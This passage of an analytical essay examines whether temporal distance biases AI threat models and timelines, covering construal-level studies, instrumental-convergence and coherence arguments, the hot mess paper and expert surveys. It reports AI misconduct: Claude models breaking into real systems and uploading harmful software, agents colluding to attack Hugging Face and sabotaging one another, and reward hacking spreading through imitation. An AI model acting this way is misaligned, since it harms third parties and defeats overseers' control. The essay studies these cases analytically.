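In another of the studies, 84 students at New York University sorted objects for four occasions, such as 38 things they might take camping. They used an average of 7.06 groups for occasions in the next few days and 5.90 for occasions the following year (d ≈ 0.83). The difference was clear for three of the occasions but not for moving to a new apartment. Here too, the researchers varied more than the distance, because some dates were vaguer than others. The near camping trip was "this upcoming weekend" in October, while the distant versions of other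 occasions were "sometime next summer" or "sometime in August". A vague date might encourage broader categories even when it is close. Wakslak (2006) reports a similar result for unlikely events: people sorted objects into broader categories and divided ongoing behaviour into fewer units.

The last of the four studies examined the structure of people's preferences. In it, 214 students rated how much they would like various experiences, such as meeting Madeleine Albright or doing homework, either very soon or months later. The researchers then mapped the experiences, placing those with similar ratings close together, and checked how well a map with few dimensions fitted the ratings. A two-dimensional map accounted for 56% of the variation in ratings of distant daily activities, but only 40% for near ones. The other two sets of experiences showed smaller differences in the same direction. Liberman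 and colleagues give no significance test for these comparisons. What someone wants to do tomorrow also depends on whether she is tired or already has plans, which would make her near-term preferences harder to map even if she thought about both dates in the same way.

CLIMR did not repeat any of these four studies or the essay experiment. They still warrant caution, because they come from the literature in which 19 of 20 randomly chosen experiments failed to replicate. The key results on days and on coping both had p-values just under 0.02, and effects from small studies with such p-values often shrink in replications.

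People can also picture the near future too neatly. *Prototypical prospection* argues that people imagine future events as more typical of their kind than past events, partly because memories have to fit what happened, such as a missed train on a holiday. If the paper is right, people could imagine next month's holiday as almost as perfect as one in ten years, and forecasts of next year's AI would be too neat in the same way as forecasts for 2060.

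### Whether outsiders seem united

Expecting a group to act together, like Hanson's united "them", is rather different from expecting a uniformly good day, so research on how people see outsiders is more relevant. The outgroup homogeneity effect is the tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of one's own.

Some findings connect this tendency with abstraction. *Zooming in and out of semantics* describes a study in which people associated words such as "we" and "ours" with particular things, like a poodle or a beet, and "they" and "theirs" with whole categories, like animals or vegetables. Bhatia and Walasek cite work by Milkman, Akinola and Chugh suggesting that people stereotype others more when they think of them abstractly. Usenet writers also used slightly more abstract language about foreigners than about family, though this may be because people usually know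 their families better.

Other findings suggest the opposite. Snyder cites research in which people who thought more concretely saw more difference between themselves and others, and felt less empathy for them. He also cites work suggesting that concrete information makes political groups and countries seem more different from each other. On this evidence, thinking abstractly about AIs could make them look more like us and less like invading aliens.

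Associations between words are also very different from beliefs about groups. Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup (*Association between abstraction level and time*, 2023) used a similar sorting task and found that people were faster when words for the future shared a key with abstract nouns, and words for the present with concrete ones. The association largely disappeared when the researchers used words for the past instead of the future. If distance produced the association, it should have appeared with words for the past as well.

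Even if distance makes outsiders look alike, those who are alike are not necessarily allies. Two supermarkets on the same street, for example, compete because they are alike. Research on shared goals, such as Henderson's 2009 work on whether physically distant groups seem to have goals in common, has the same ambiguity. Two people share a goal if both want clean air for everyone, but also if each wants the last seat on a train for himself. Only the first kind of shared goal unites them. To test Hanson's claim, an experimenter should ask people whether members of a distant group would make sacrifices to help one another.

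### Judgements about AI

None of these studies asked anyone to predict what AI will do, so applying them to forecasts of transformative AI requires an analogy from weddings, camping trips and essays. The analogy is weak in at least one important way. Most participants imagined their own lives, and they knew a great deal about next week and much less about next year, so distance changed how much detail they had. Most people know few details about how AI is built or used even today. They may already imagine AI next year in so little detail that moving the date to 2060 can't remove much more.

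The contrast between near and distant AI could be larger for specialists than for the public. An engineer who knows which systems failed last month might picture next year's AI in great detail and the AI of 2060 hardly at all. But she might also know not to treat the missing details as unimportant.

Researchers could test all three parts of the claim with an experiment that varies only an AI system's date of arrival. To test for simplicity, they could ask participants how many separate obstacles could delay the system's use. To test for purpose, they could describe an accident involving the system and ask how likely it is that someone, or the system itself, intended it. To test for unity, they could ask whether copies of the system working for rival firms would side with each other against their owners.

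| Claim about distant events | Best evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| They look simpler | Less vivid imagined events (D’Argembeau and Van der Linden); more abstract wording about fixed events (Bhatia and Walasek) | Detail often falls with distance, but familiarity and type of text may explain much of this; a belief that the events *are* simple remains untested |
| They look more purposeful | The essay experiment that Liberman and colleagues describe | Suggests that people neglect the pressures on a known agent; does not test whether they see purpose in accidents |
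| They look more unified | More uniform days and coping in small student samples (Liberman and colleagues) | Changed content or ordinary ignorance could explain the results; evidence on outsiders is mixed and mostly about similarity rather than alliance |

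## Whether distance explains the unified agents in AI threat models

In many early threat models, a single AI with a fixed goal gathers resources, stops anyone from switching it off, and defeats humanity because people are in its way. Hanson's charge would lead us to expect such a simple, agentic and coherent picture from people thinking about something remote. But proponents of these threat models gave reasons for them, and the results of experiments on whether distance makes outsiders look united are too mixed to explain the picture on their own. We can judge whether distance is responsible by examining those reasons, comparing threat models that other people wrote from a similar distance, and looking at how AI systems have behaved since.

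### Why most goals might lead to the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a robot designed only to play chess could be dangerous. It can't win games while it is off, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would probably help it win more games, and to protect its current goal, because it would win fewer chess games if somebody changed that goal to playing draughts. Omohundro expected such tendencies in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers counteracted them.

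The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He claimed that an AI of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a very intelligent AI won't necessarily have sensible goals. But a few intermediate aims, such as surviving and acquiring resources, help with nearly all final goals. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, shows how the need for resources creates conflict between goals that look compatible. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, a world of red cubes would satisfy both, but they become rivals if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

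This argument doesn't explain why there would be only one AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued separately that the first project to build a superintelligent system might get far enough ahead to stop all its rivals. That depends on very fast progress, which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about. Someone could therefore reject the idea of a single AI and still expect many AIs to compete for resources.

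None of these steps depends on when AI arrives. The chess robot has the same reason to avoid being turned off next month as in 2060. If distance distorted the argument, it probably did so at the step from having a reason to do something to doing it regardless of the consequences. People have a reason to acquire more money, whatever their goals, but most don't rob banks to get it.

### Why inconsistent preferences might not last

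A second argument tries to justify that step by showing that an AI with inconsistent preferences would lose money. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. If it has a pear, it will pay a cent to swap it for a banana, another cent to swap the banana for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for a pear. It then has a pear again but is three cents poorer, and a trader who repeats the cycle a thousand times will make $30.

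No set of numbers can describe these preferences, because the value of an apple would have to be greater than itself:

apple > banana > pear > apple.

John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences avoid such cycles and meet a few other conditions acts as if it assigns every outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. If losses like the three cents push AIs to become consistent, they might all become maximisers of this kind, which would pursue their goals as relentlessly as Omohundro's robot.

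Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, discusses the AI researcher Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that twitches on the ground might value only that exact series of twitches. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home may have wanted a short visit, so her choices needn't be inconsistent. If consistency is compatible with every possible behaviour, the coherence argument can't show that a consistent AI will be dangerous.

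Grace replies that consistency can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. She also distinguishes behaviour from the preferences that produce it. In her example, two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple is more likely to drive away.

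Grace applies this to an imaginary assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and later accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership with classes she can't attend. If the assistant prefers to save her money, it has a reason to make its preferences more consistent, and so do the people who built it. Grace expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed on average, because a system that sometimes works for a result and sometimes against it wastes effort.

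She does not claim to know how strong this pressure is. People have stayed inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years, and the pressure may not apply at all to a system with nothing like preferences.

### How much consistency follows

In her 2022 article, Grace asks how far the pressure would take a real system, since an AI that corrects itself may not even become more consistent. The AI in the earlier example prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. If it also values oranges the same as bananas, it will sometimes treat oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse. It could respond by valuing oranges and pears equally, but the original cycle would remain. Grace suspects that such failures are rarer than real improvements, but she doesn't know.

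She also points out that nothing can maximise utility perfectly, because no physical system could do so large a calculation. Real systems lie on a range. At one end is a thermostat that keeps a room at 68 degrees, and far along it is a machine that would buy research and build a mining empire to do the same job. A household robot might follow a huge number of rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It could reliably tidy the house without ever looking for new ways to do it, and nothing in it would push it to become more consistent.

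Buyers may prefer systems like that. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. If extreme maximisers are as destructive as the theory implies, customers also have a reason to avoid them. In addition, a system gains little from collecting resources unless its goals reach far into the future. For example, a chess player who cares only about winning her current timed game shouldn't spend the time earning money for better training.

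Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that earlier work already answers Grace's objections, or that slight changes to the argument avoid them. For example, an AI wouldn't have to be a perfect maximiser to be dangerous, and Grace thinks people are close enough to maximisers to be alarming. Her objections therefore don't refute the argument, but they make it depend on how quickly systems become consistent and how consistent a system must be before it can do serious harm.

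Abstraction bias could plausibly lead forecasters to expect AIs to be unified agents. They can easily go from arguing that something pushes AIs towards consistency to picturing an AI that is already fully consistent. Distance might encourage this, but so might convenience, since perfect maximisers are much easier to reason about than systems that work like elaborate thermostats. Economists use perfect maximisers even to model next week's prices, and Hanson uses them to argue for a peaceful future with many AIs.

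### Threat models without a single agent

Other people have pictured advanced AI without a unified agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described a future in which AI provides many separate services. One might translate documents, another design computer chips and a third test the designs. Together they could do everything a superintelligent agent could, including developing better AI, but none of them would need long-term goals of its own. Drexler still saw dangers, such as people using the services to cause harm.

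The AI researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like* the same year. In the first half, AI systems get better at achieving what people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and society gradually loses its ability to pursue what people actually want, such as less crime. In the second half, many separate systems seek influence. They behave well while that serves them, until a shock such as a war makes a large number fail at once.

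*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a threat that does not require AI to seek power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people may lose control without anyone having planned it.

These authors were also writing about something that hadn't happened yet, and Hanson was already describing a decentralised future in 2008, the year of Omohundro's paper. So distance alone can't explain why some people pictured a single agent, though it could have made one easier for them to imagine.

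The dates of the threat models fit Hanson's charge, but what people learned about AI could also explain the pattern. The best-known single-agent models come from 2008 to 2014, while the ones with many parts come from 2019 and 2025, when transformative AI seemed closer. Construal-level theory predicts that people add detail as an event approaches. But by 2019, people had also seen systems that translated text and recognised faces without pursuing any larger aim, so Drexler could have thought of services without feeling that transformative AI was closer.

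A better test would compare threat models written in the same year, with the same evidence available, by people who expected AI to arrive at different times. If distance matters, those who expected AI later should describe fewer and more unified agents. Nobody seems to have run this test, and comparing a handful of famous works can't substitute for it.

The alternatives are also abstract. *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses the economy, culture and the state, each of which contains millions of people who disagree. Distance could have made all these accounts simpler without introducing agents into them.

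A threat model's wording can also make many AIs seem like a single agent. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay noticed that a takeover story by the researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the name "Alex" both for one copy of an AI model and for all the copies together. A reader who thinks of the copies as one character may not ask how they agree on a plan.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has argued for nearly the opposite of the old picture. His hot mess theory holds that as things become more intelligent, a single goal explains less of what they do. *The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), who include Sohl-Dickstein, tests this by splitting the errors of AI models into two parts:

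error = bias² + variance.

The researchers put the same question to a model at least 30 times. Bias is how far its average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its individual answers differ from their average. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias, while one that gives a different wrong answer each time has a lot of variance. The researchers define

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error,

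so a score of 0 means that all the error is consistent, and a score of 1 means that none of it is.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. When models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from inconsistency. This was also true when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though both groups were about equally accurate.

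Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest questions, although the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

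The study also reports a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. This is evidence about how people picture intelligent things, rather than how those things behave. It counts slightly against Hanson's charge, because these people didn't automatically picture intelligent things as unified.

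Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their tasks had clear correct answers, and they expect consistent errors to dominate if developers train a powerful AI towards the wrong target.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM disputes this conclusion. He points out that a model could make almost no errors and still score as highly incoherent if its few errors varied, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would score as perfectly coherent. He also argues that the small models in the imitation experiment made errors because they lacked ability, not because they had bad intentions, so their errors aren't evidence about whether a capable AI would pursue a wrong goal.

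A simple calculation supports part of this criticism. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly most of the time but gives one particular wrong answer with probability *p*. With squared error, one of three versions of the measure that the researchers used, its average error is 2*p*, of which 2*p*² is bias and 2*p*(1 − *p*) is variance. Then

error-incoherence = 1 − *p*.

If the model takes a harmful action one time in ten, 90% of its error counts as incoherent, even though the action is the same each time. One of the study's authors replied to RobertM that a deceptive AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. But the score could not reveal a deceptive AI that misbehaved only rarely, or that behaved well whenever researchers were measuring it.

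The finding about longer reasoning has held up better, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers seem plausible than a short one. The variation would then come from the questions rather than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

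Replying to critics, one of the study's authors accepted that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured, which is whether errors are consistent across separate attempts. The study did not measure whether a model's errors are consistent within one attempt. This matters a great deal for threat models, because an AI could choose a different wrong aim on each attempt and then pursue it single-mindedly for hours.

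### Claude models in real systems

Anthropic examined several long attempts of this kind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It had found four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, and each run had roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

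In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public repository while repeatedly describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. Investigators reran the model from various points with changed evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but pursued the task much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise a real system.

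This is clear evidence of goal pursuit. Nobody had asked Mythos 5 to acquire money, but it looked for some because it needed to pay for a phone number to open an account. This is a small example of what Omohundro predicted, since money was useful for an unrelated goal.

The other incidents were more mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns from the same position. This is the kind of inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues measured.

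The incidents lacked some features of the older threat models. Each involved one copy of a model working on a task that someone had given it, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the task and no attempt to hide evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems only after it had tried and failed to abandon its task, whereas Omohundro's chess-playing robot would have tried to keep playing.

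Anthropic was assessing its own products, and it has changed its assessment before. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because it believed the models' written statements about a simulation. It has since hired the research organisation METR to investigate independently.

### Agents that join together

AI agents did work together in another incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents that were supposed to work separately, but they found ways to communicate and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, according to Axios's *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Many recognised that the attack had nothing to do with their assignment and continued anyway. Some agents asked others that were near the end of their runs, or had already seen forbidden answers, to give up their own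 chance of success in experiments that might help the group.

This looks much more like Hanson's united "them" than anything in Anthropic's four incidents. It also contradicts the idea that every agent will put its own survival first, since one agent described its sacrifice as rational. But Will Anderson (2026) observes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the agents stayed focused on their cybersecurity tests rather than acquiring a grander aim. He contrasts this with classic threat models, in which an AI pursues the same hidden goal wherever it is.

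The unity may also have come from training. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training the agents to work as subordinates in a team made them more willing to defer to others. By contrast, he describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents sharing a software project had slightly different instructions about which programming language to use. The agents tried to shut one another down and escalated to sabotage. Hanson's doubt that AIs will naturally form one side therefore still has some support.

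The Hugging Face incident can't show how much the agents influenced one another. Anderson suspects an agent would probably have found the shared messages only if it was already looking for a way to cheat. Researchers can deal with this problem experimentally by controlling what each agent sees. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents.

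Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test. It could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which was against the rules. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they saw a record in which a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheating reduced further cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) cheated too.

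Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. Warnings from honest agents reduced the cheating rate after three rounds from 30% to 12%.

Copying a neighbour was enough to make many of the agents misbehave in the same way, and no agent needed to care whether the others succeeded. An observer who saw only the result could easily mistake it for a conspiracy. The cheating also didn't last when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, agents that had seen cheating accepted did carry the habit to a new problem within the same conversation, but it largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over from written notes.

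Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks involved a single faulty test, so the figures don't measure how often such spreading would begin in ordinary use. Models also differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a separate study in which most of the Google DeepMind agents obeyed instructions not to cheat while they worked together on mathematical proofs.

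### Which parts of the picture have held

So far, the old picture has been most accurate about means. AI systems have pursued goals further than anyone wanted and have sought things nobody assigned them because those things were useful. That part of the picture came from an argument about means and ends, and its accuracy is a reason not to dismiss it as a product of distance.

The unified-agent picture has been least accurate about the fixed goal. The goals in these incidents mostly came from the task at hand, and whether a model broke the rules depended heavily on its instructions, the evidence it had and what other agents were doing. No single AI dominates either, since several companies run very large numbers of copies. Agents can act in unity, but not reliably. Hundreds cooperated in one setting and sabotaged each other in another. Some agents tried to stop their own tasks and others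 accepted the loss of their runs, whereas Omohundro's argument would suggest that they try to avoid shutdown.

These failures don't show that distance caused the mistakes. Omohundro and Bostrom were also describing systems far more capable than today's, which might behave differently for several reasons. Developers are training AI to complete longer tasks reliably, which should push it to act more consistently. A task that is hard for today's models may be easy for later ones, and larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. Averaging several attempts also reduces variance. Hägele and colleagues found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, so the average of 32 answers had about a thirty-second of the variance of a single answer. They note that averaging is often impractical in the real world, where an action can't be undone. But copies of an AI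 could compare plans before any of them acted.

A very capable system might not need much consistency anyway. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that

effective capability = total capability × share applied coherently.

Under this rule, a system with ten times its opponents' capability would still be three times as effective as they are if it applied only 30% of its capability coherently and they applied all of theirs.

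It is equally possible that the unified agents in older threat models will never appear. Customers may keep preferring systems that follow instructions, and many AIs with different owners may keep interfering with each other. Evidence for a fixed goal would be stronger if a model pursued the same unassigned goal in unrelated tasks, across separate copies, and when it had no reason to think anyone was watching. Anthropic looked for goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents and found none, but a more capable system with such a goal would be better at hiding it.

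## How distance could shift AI timelines and confidence in them

Abstraction can make people expect transformative AI too early or too late, because the details a forecaster leaves out may be obstacles or shortcuts. Moving all timelines back would therefore not reliably correct for it.

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be able to run a company in six years, but she has overlooked a step that will take three, such as learning to manage projects that last for months. With that step included, her forecast would be nine years. Another forecaster knows of one route to the same result and gives it a 30% chance of succeeding within five years. He has overlooked a second route that is equally likely to succeed. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

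1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

Both forecasters pictured the future too simply, but she expected AI too early and he thought it less likely than he should have. Averaging their forecasts with many others would remove these errors only if people overlooked obstacles and shortcuts about equally.

Abstraction could also make a forecaster too sure of her date without changing the date itself. She might say "2032, give or take a year" when she should allow five years either way. Trope and Liberman expected this error, and moving her date wouldn't fix it.

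### Confidence, optimism and the length of tasks

*Predicting the near and distant future* (Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope, 2006) reports four studies of how distance in time affects confidence in predictions. In the first, people used a theory to predict the results of psychology experiments, and they felt more confident when the experiments were further in the future. In the other three, people predicted their own scores on near and distant tests. When the test was distant, they relied on how much they thought they knew about the subject and disregarded whether the questions would be multiple-choice or open-ended.

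Some of these people must have been mistaken, because the format of a test matters as much next year as next week, and postponing an experiment doesn't make it more likely to confirm a theory. But the difference in confidence doesn't show whether people were too sure of the distant experiments or too doubtful about the near ones.

A forecaster with a general theory of AI progress might react the same way. If she thinks capability rises steadily with computing power, she may feel surer about 2040 than about 2027, because she can name the chip shortage that might spoil her 2027 forecast but can't yet name the shortages that will come in the 2030s.

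*Accuracy, Error, and Bias in Predictions for Real Versus Hypothetical Events* (Armor and Sackett, 2006) compared people's predictions of their own performance with their results. In the first experiment, 38 students estimated how well they would do in a scavenger hunt. Half knew they would have to take part, and the others learned this only after making their predictions. Across three experiments, people who expected to do the task predicted their performance accurately. Those who didn't expect to do it overestimated their performance, often by a large margin, and their predictions didn't correlate with how they did.

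Abstraction may not explain this result. Real and hypothetical tasks differ in likelihood, and in CLIMR likelihood had almost no effect on abstraction. Armor and Sackett's fourth experiment suggested that people were too optimistic about hypothetical tasks because the tasks were uncertain, rather than because people had thought too little about them. Perhaps people allow themselves a generous guess when they don't expect it to be tested. A forecast for 2060 would then give them the same freedom, and the remedy would be to score their forecasts more often rather than to make them think in more detail.

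Experience doesn't remove this kind of optimism entirely. Armor and Sackett cite a 1993 analysis of professional financial forecasts, in which the analysts became less optimistic as the forecast date approached but were still optimistic in their nearest predictions.

The effect of optimism on an AI timeline is harder to predict. An engineer predicting when her own team will finish a system is like a student predicting her own score, so we might expect her date to be too early. But for someone who fears AI, a later date is more optimistic.

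A third group of experiments, on estimates of task length, points towards later dates. In his thesis at the Simula Research Laboratory and the University of Oslo, *Looking at the World from a Distance*, Kanten found that people expected a task to take longer when it was further in the future or more hypothetical, or when he had first led them to think abstractly. His explanation is that units of time seem shorter to people thinking abstractly, so they estimate that the same work will take more of those units.

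Kanten and his supervisor, Karl Halvor Teigen, also asked students to guess what such an experiment would find. Students with little background in psychology had no consistent opinion, but second-year psychology students consistently and wrongly guessed that distance would shorten the estimates. Their guess was plausible, because a distant task seems simpler and more manageable. Anyone who uses construal-level theory to judge whether an AI timeline is too short or too long could make a similar mistake. A person who thinks about a task in detail may notice obstacles and add time, or make a neat plan and subtract time.

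These experiments are a weak basis for correcting forecasts. CLIMR repeated none of them, and most attempts to repeat other construal-level experiments have failed. Kanten's explanation also depends on distance making people think more abstractly, and that effect seems small.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

AI researchers have given very different dates for what looks like the same event, depending on how the question describes it. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for AI Impacts (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question asked about every *occupation* instead, the combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

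The two dates seem incompatible. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task human workers do can presumably do every job. In both questions, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

The gap recurs across surveys. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for full automation of labour. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, in which 352 researchers gave full automation of labour a 50% chance within 122 years, also far later than the date for tasks.

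It isn't a product of the statistics either. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) went back to the raw answers from 2023. Half of the respondents had said how many years it would take for the event to reach a certain probability, and the other half had said how likely the event was within a certain number of years. The median answers differ greatly in both formats.

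| Machines can do every ... | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 20 | 30% |
| Occupation | 70 | 2% |

Abstraction may explain the difference. "Every task" is broad enough that someone can answer by thinking about the general trend in AI. Before people estimated when all occupations would be automated, they had to give estimates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. By then they had probably pictured some particular obstacles. They most often named occupations in computing and mathematics, the category closest to their own work. People may see the most obstacles in the jobs they know best, although they may also like to think that their own jobs are especially difficult.

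Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, and they offer several other explanations. The question about tasks told people to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science, while the question about occupations did not. We can check roughly how much this could explain. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original analysis, tasks reach 80% in 2110, the same year in which occupations reach 50%. If a disruption that permanently stopped AI progress explained the difference, its probability *q* would have to satisfy

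(1 − *q*) × 0.8 = 0.5,

so *q* would be 37.5%. That is a lot of pessimism about science. It also fails to fit the earlier dates. Tasks reach 50% in 2047, so occupations should have about a 31% chance by then, but they reach only 20% by 2051. Temporary disruptions could explain more of the early gap, but researchers would have to expect some very long ones.

People may instead have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Surgery requires physical skill, and robots were behind chatbots in 2023. This explanation fits the size of the gap better, but it is hard to separate from abstraction, because forgetting about plumbing when thinking of "every task" is also a way of leaving out detail. Some people may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and imagined hospitals replacing their surgeons, which would take longer.

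A future survey could test whether the examples matter by asking some people about tasks only after they have considered surgeons and truck drivers. If their forecast dates moved several decades later, the concrete examples would probably be the cause.

Even that result wouldn't show that distance biases timelines, because both groups were considering the same future from the same year and only the wording differed. It also wouldn't show which answer was better, since people who think about surgeons may notice real obstacles or may fail to imagine ways around them.

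However, the wording affects which date the public hears. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave the dates for both tasks and occupations, and the other 13 gave neither. He recommends combining the answers, which produces a 50% date of 2073.

### Asking for a year or a probability

The format of the answer also affects the forecast date, even when the event is described the same way. In the 2023 survey, people who gave a year for each probability put the 50% date for machines doing every task 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

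The effect also appeared in the earlier surveys, and Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate. One plausible cause is that respondents infer part of their answer from the question. If a survey asks for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years, a respondent may assume that these are the years over which reasonable people disagree and spread her probability across them.

Answers about AI's dangers may be even less stable. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) describes a survey on the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike.

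Construal-level theory isn't needed to explain why one group's timeline was twice as long as another's when both read the same definition. If distance also shifts timelines, its effect would have to be very large to be noticeable among these differences in wording. Researchers who want to detect it should at least keep the description and the answer format the same.

Newer surveys use more exact definitions, but they still need careful reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. Its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires a commercial system to outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the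 panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

Experts' median date of 2050 for an even chance of AGI depends on an assumption to which they gave a median probability of 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the two medians together imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. On the same assumption, experts gave a 75% chance by 2065, which implies about a 60% chance overall. The overall 50% date therefore lies between 2050 and 2065.

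### How forecasts have fared

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but many forecasts for earlier dates can be scored now. The largest set comes from a tournament that began in 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

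The participants greatly underestimated AI progress. They predicted scores on three benchmarks and the year AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts gave the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%.

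Forecasters in the same tournament erred in the opposite direction on green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

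This contrast counts against distance as a general explanation. The forecasts came from the same tournament and looked only a few years ahead, yet forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Working close to a technology therefore didn't reliably improve their forecasts.

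Another result favours abstraction. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and such a rule is about as abstract as forecasting can be. The forecasters' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the rule either. The rule did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen, so it might do worse when a trend breaks.

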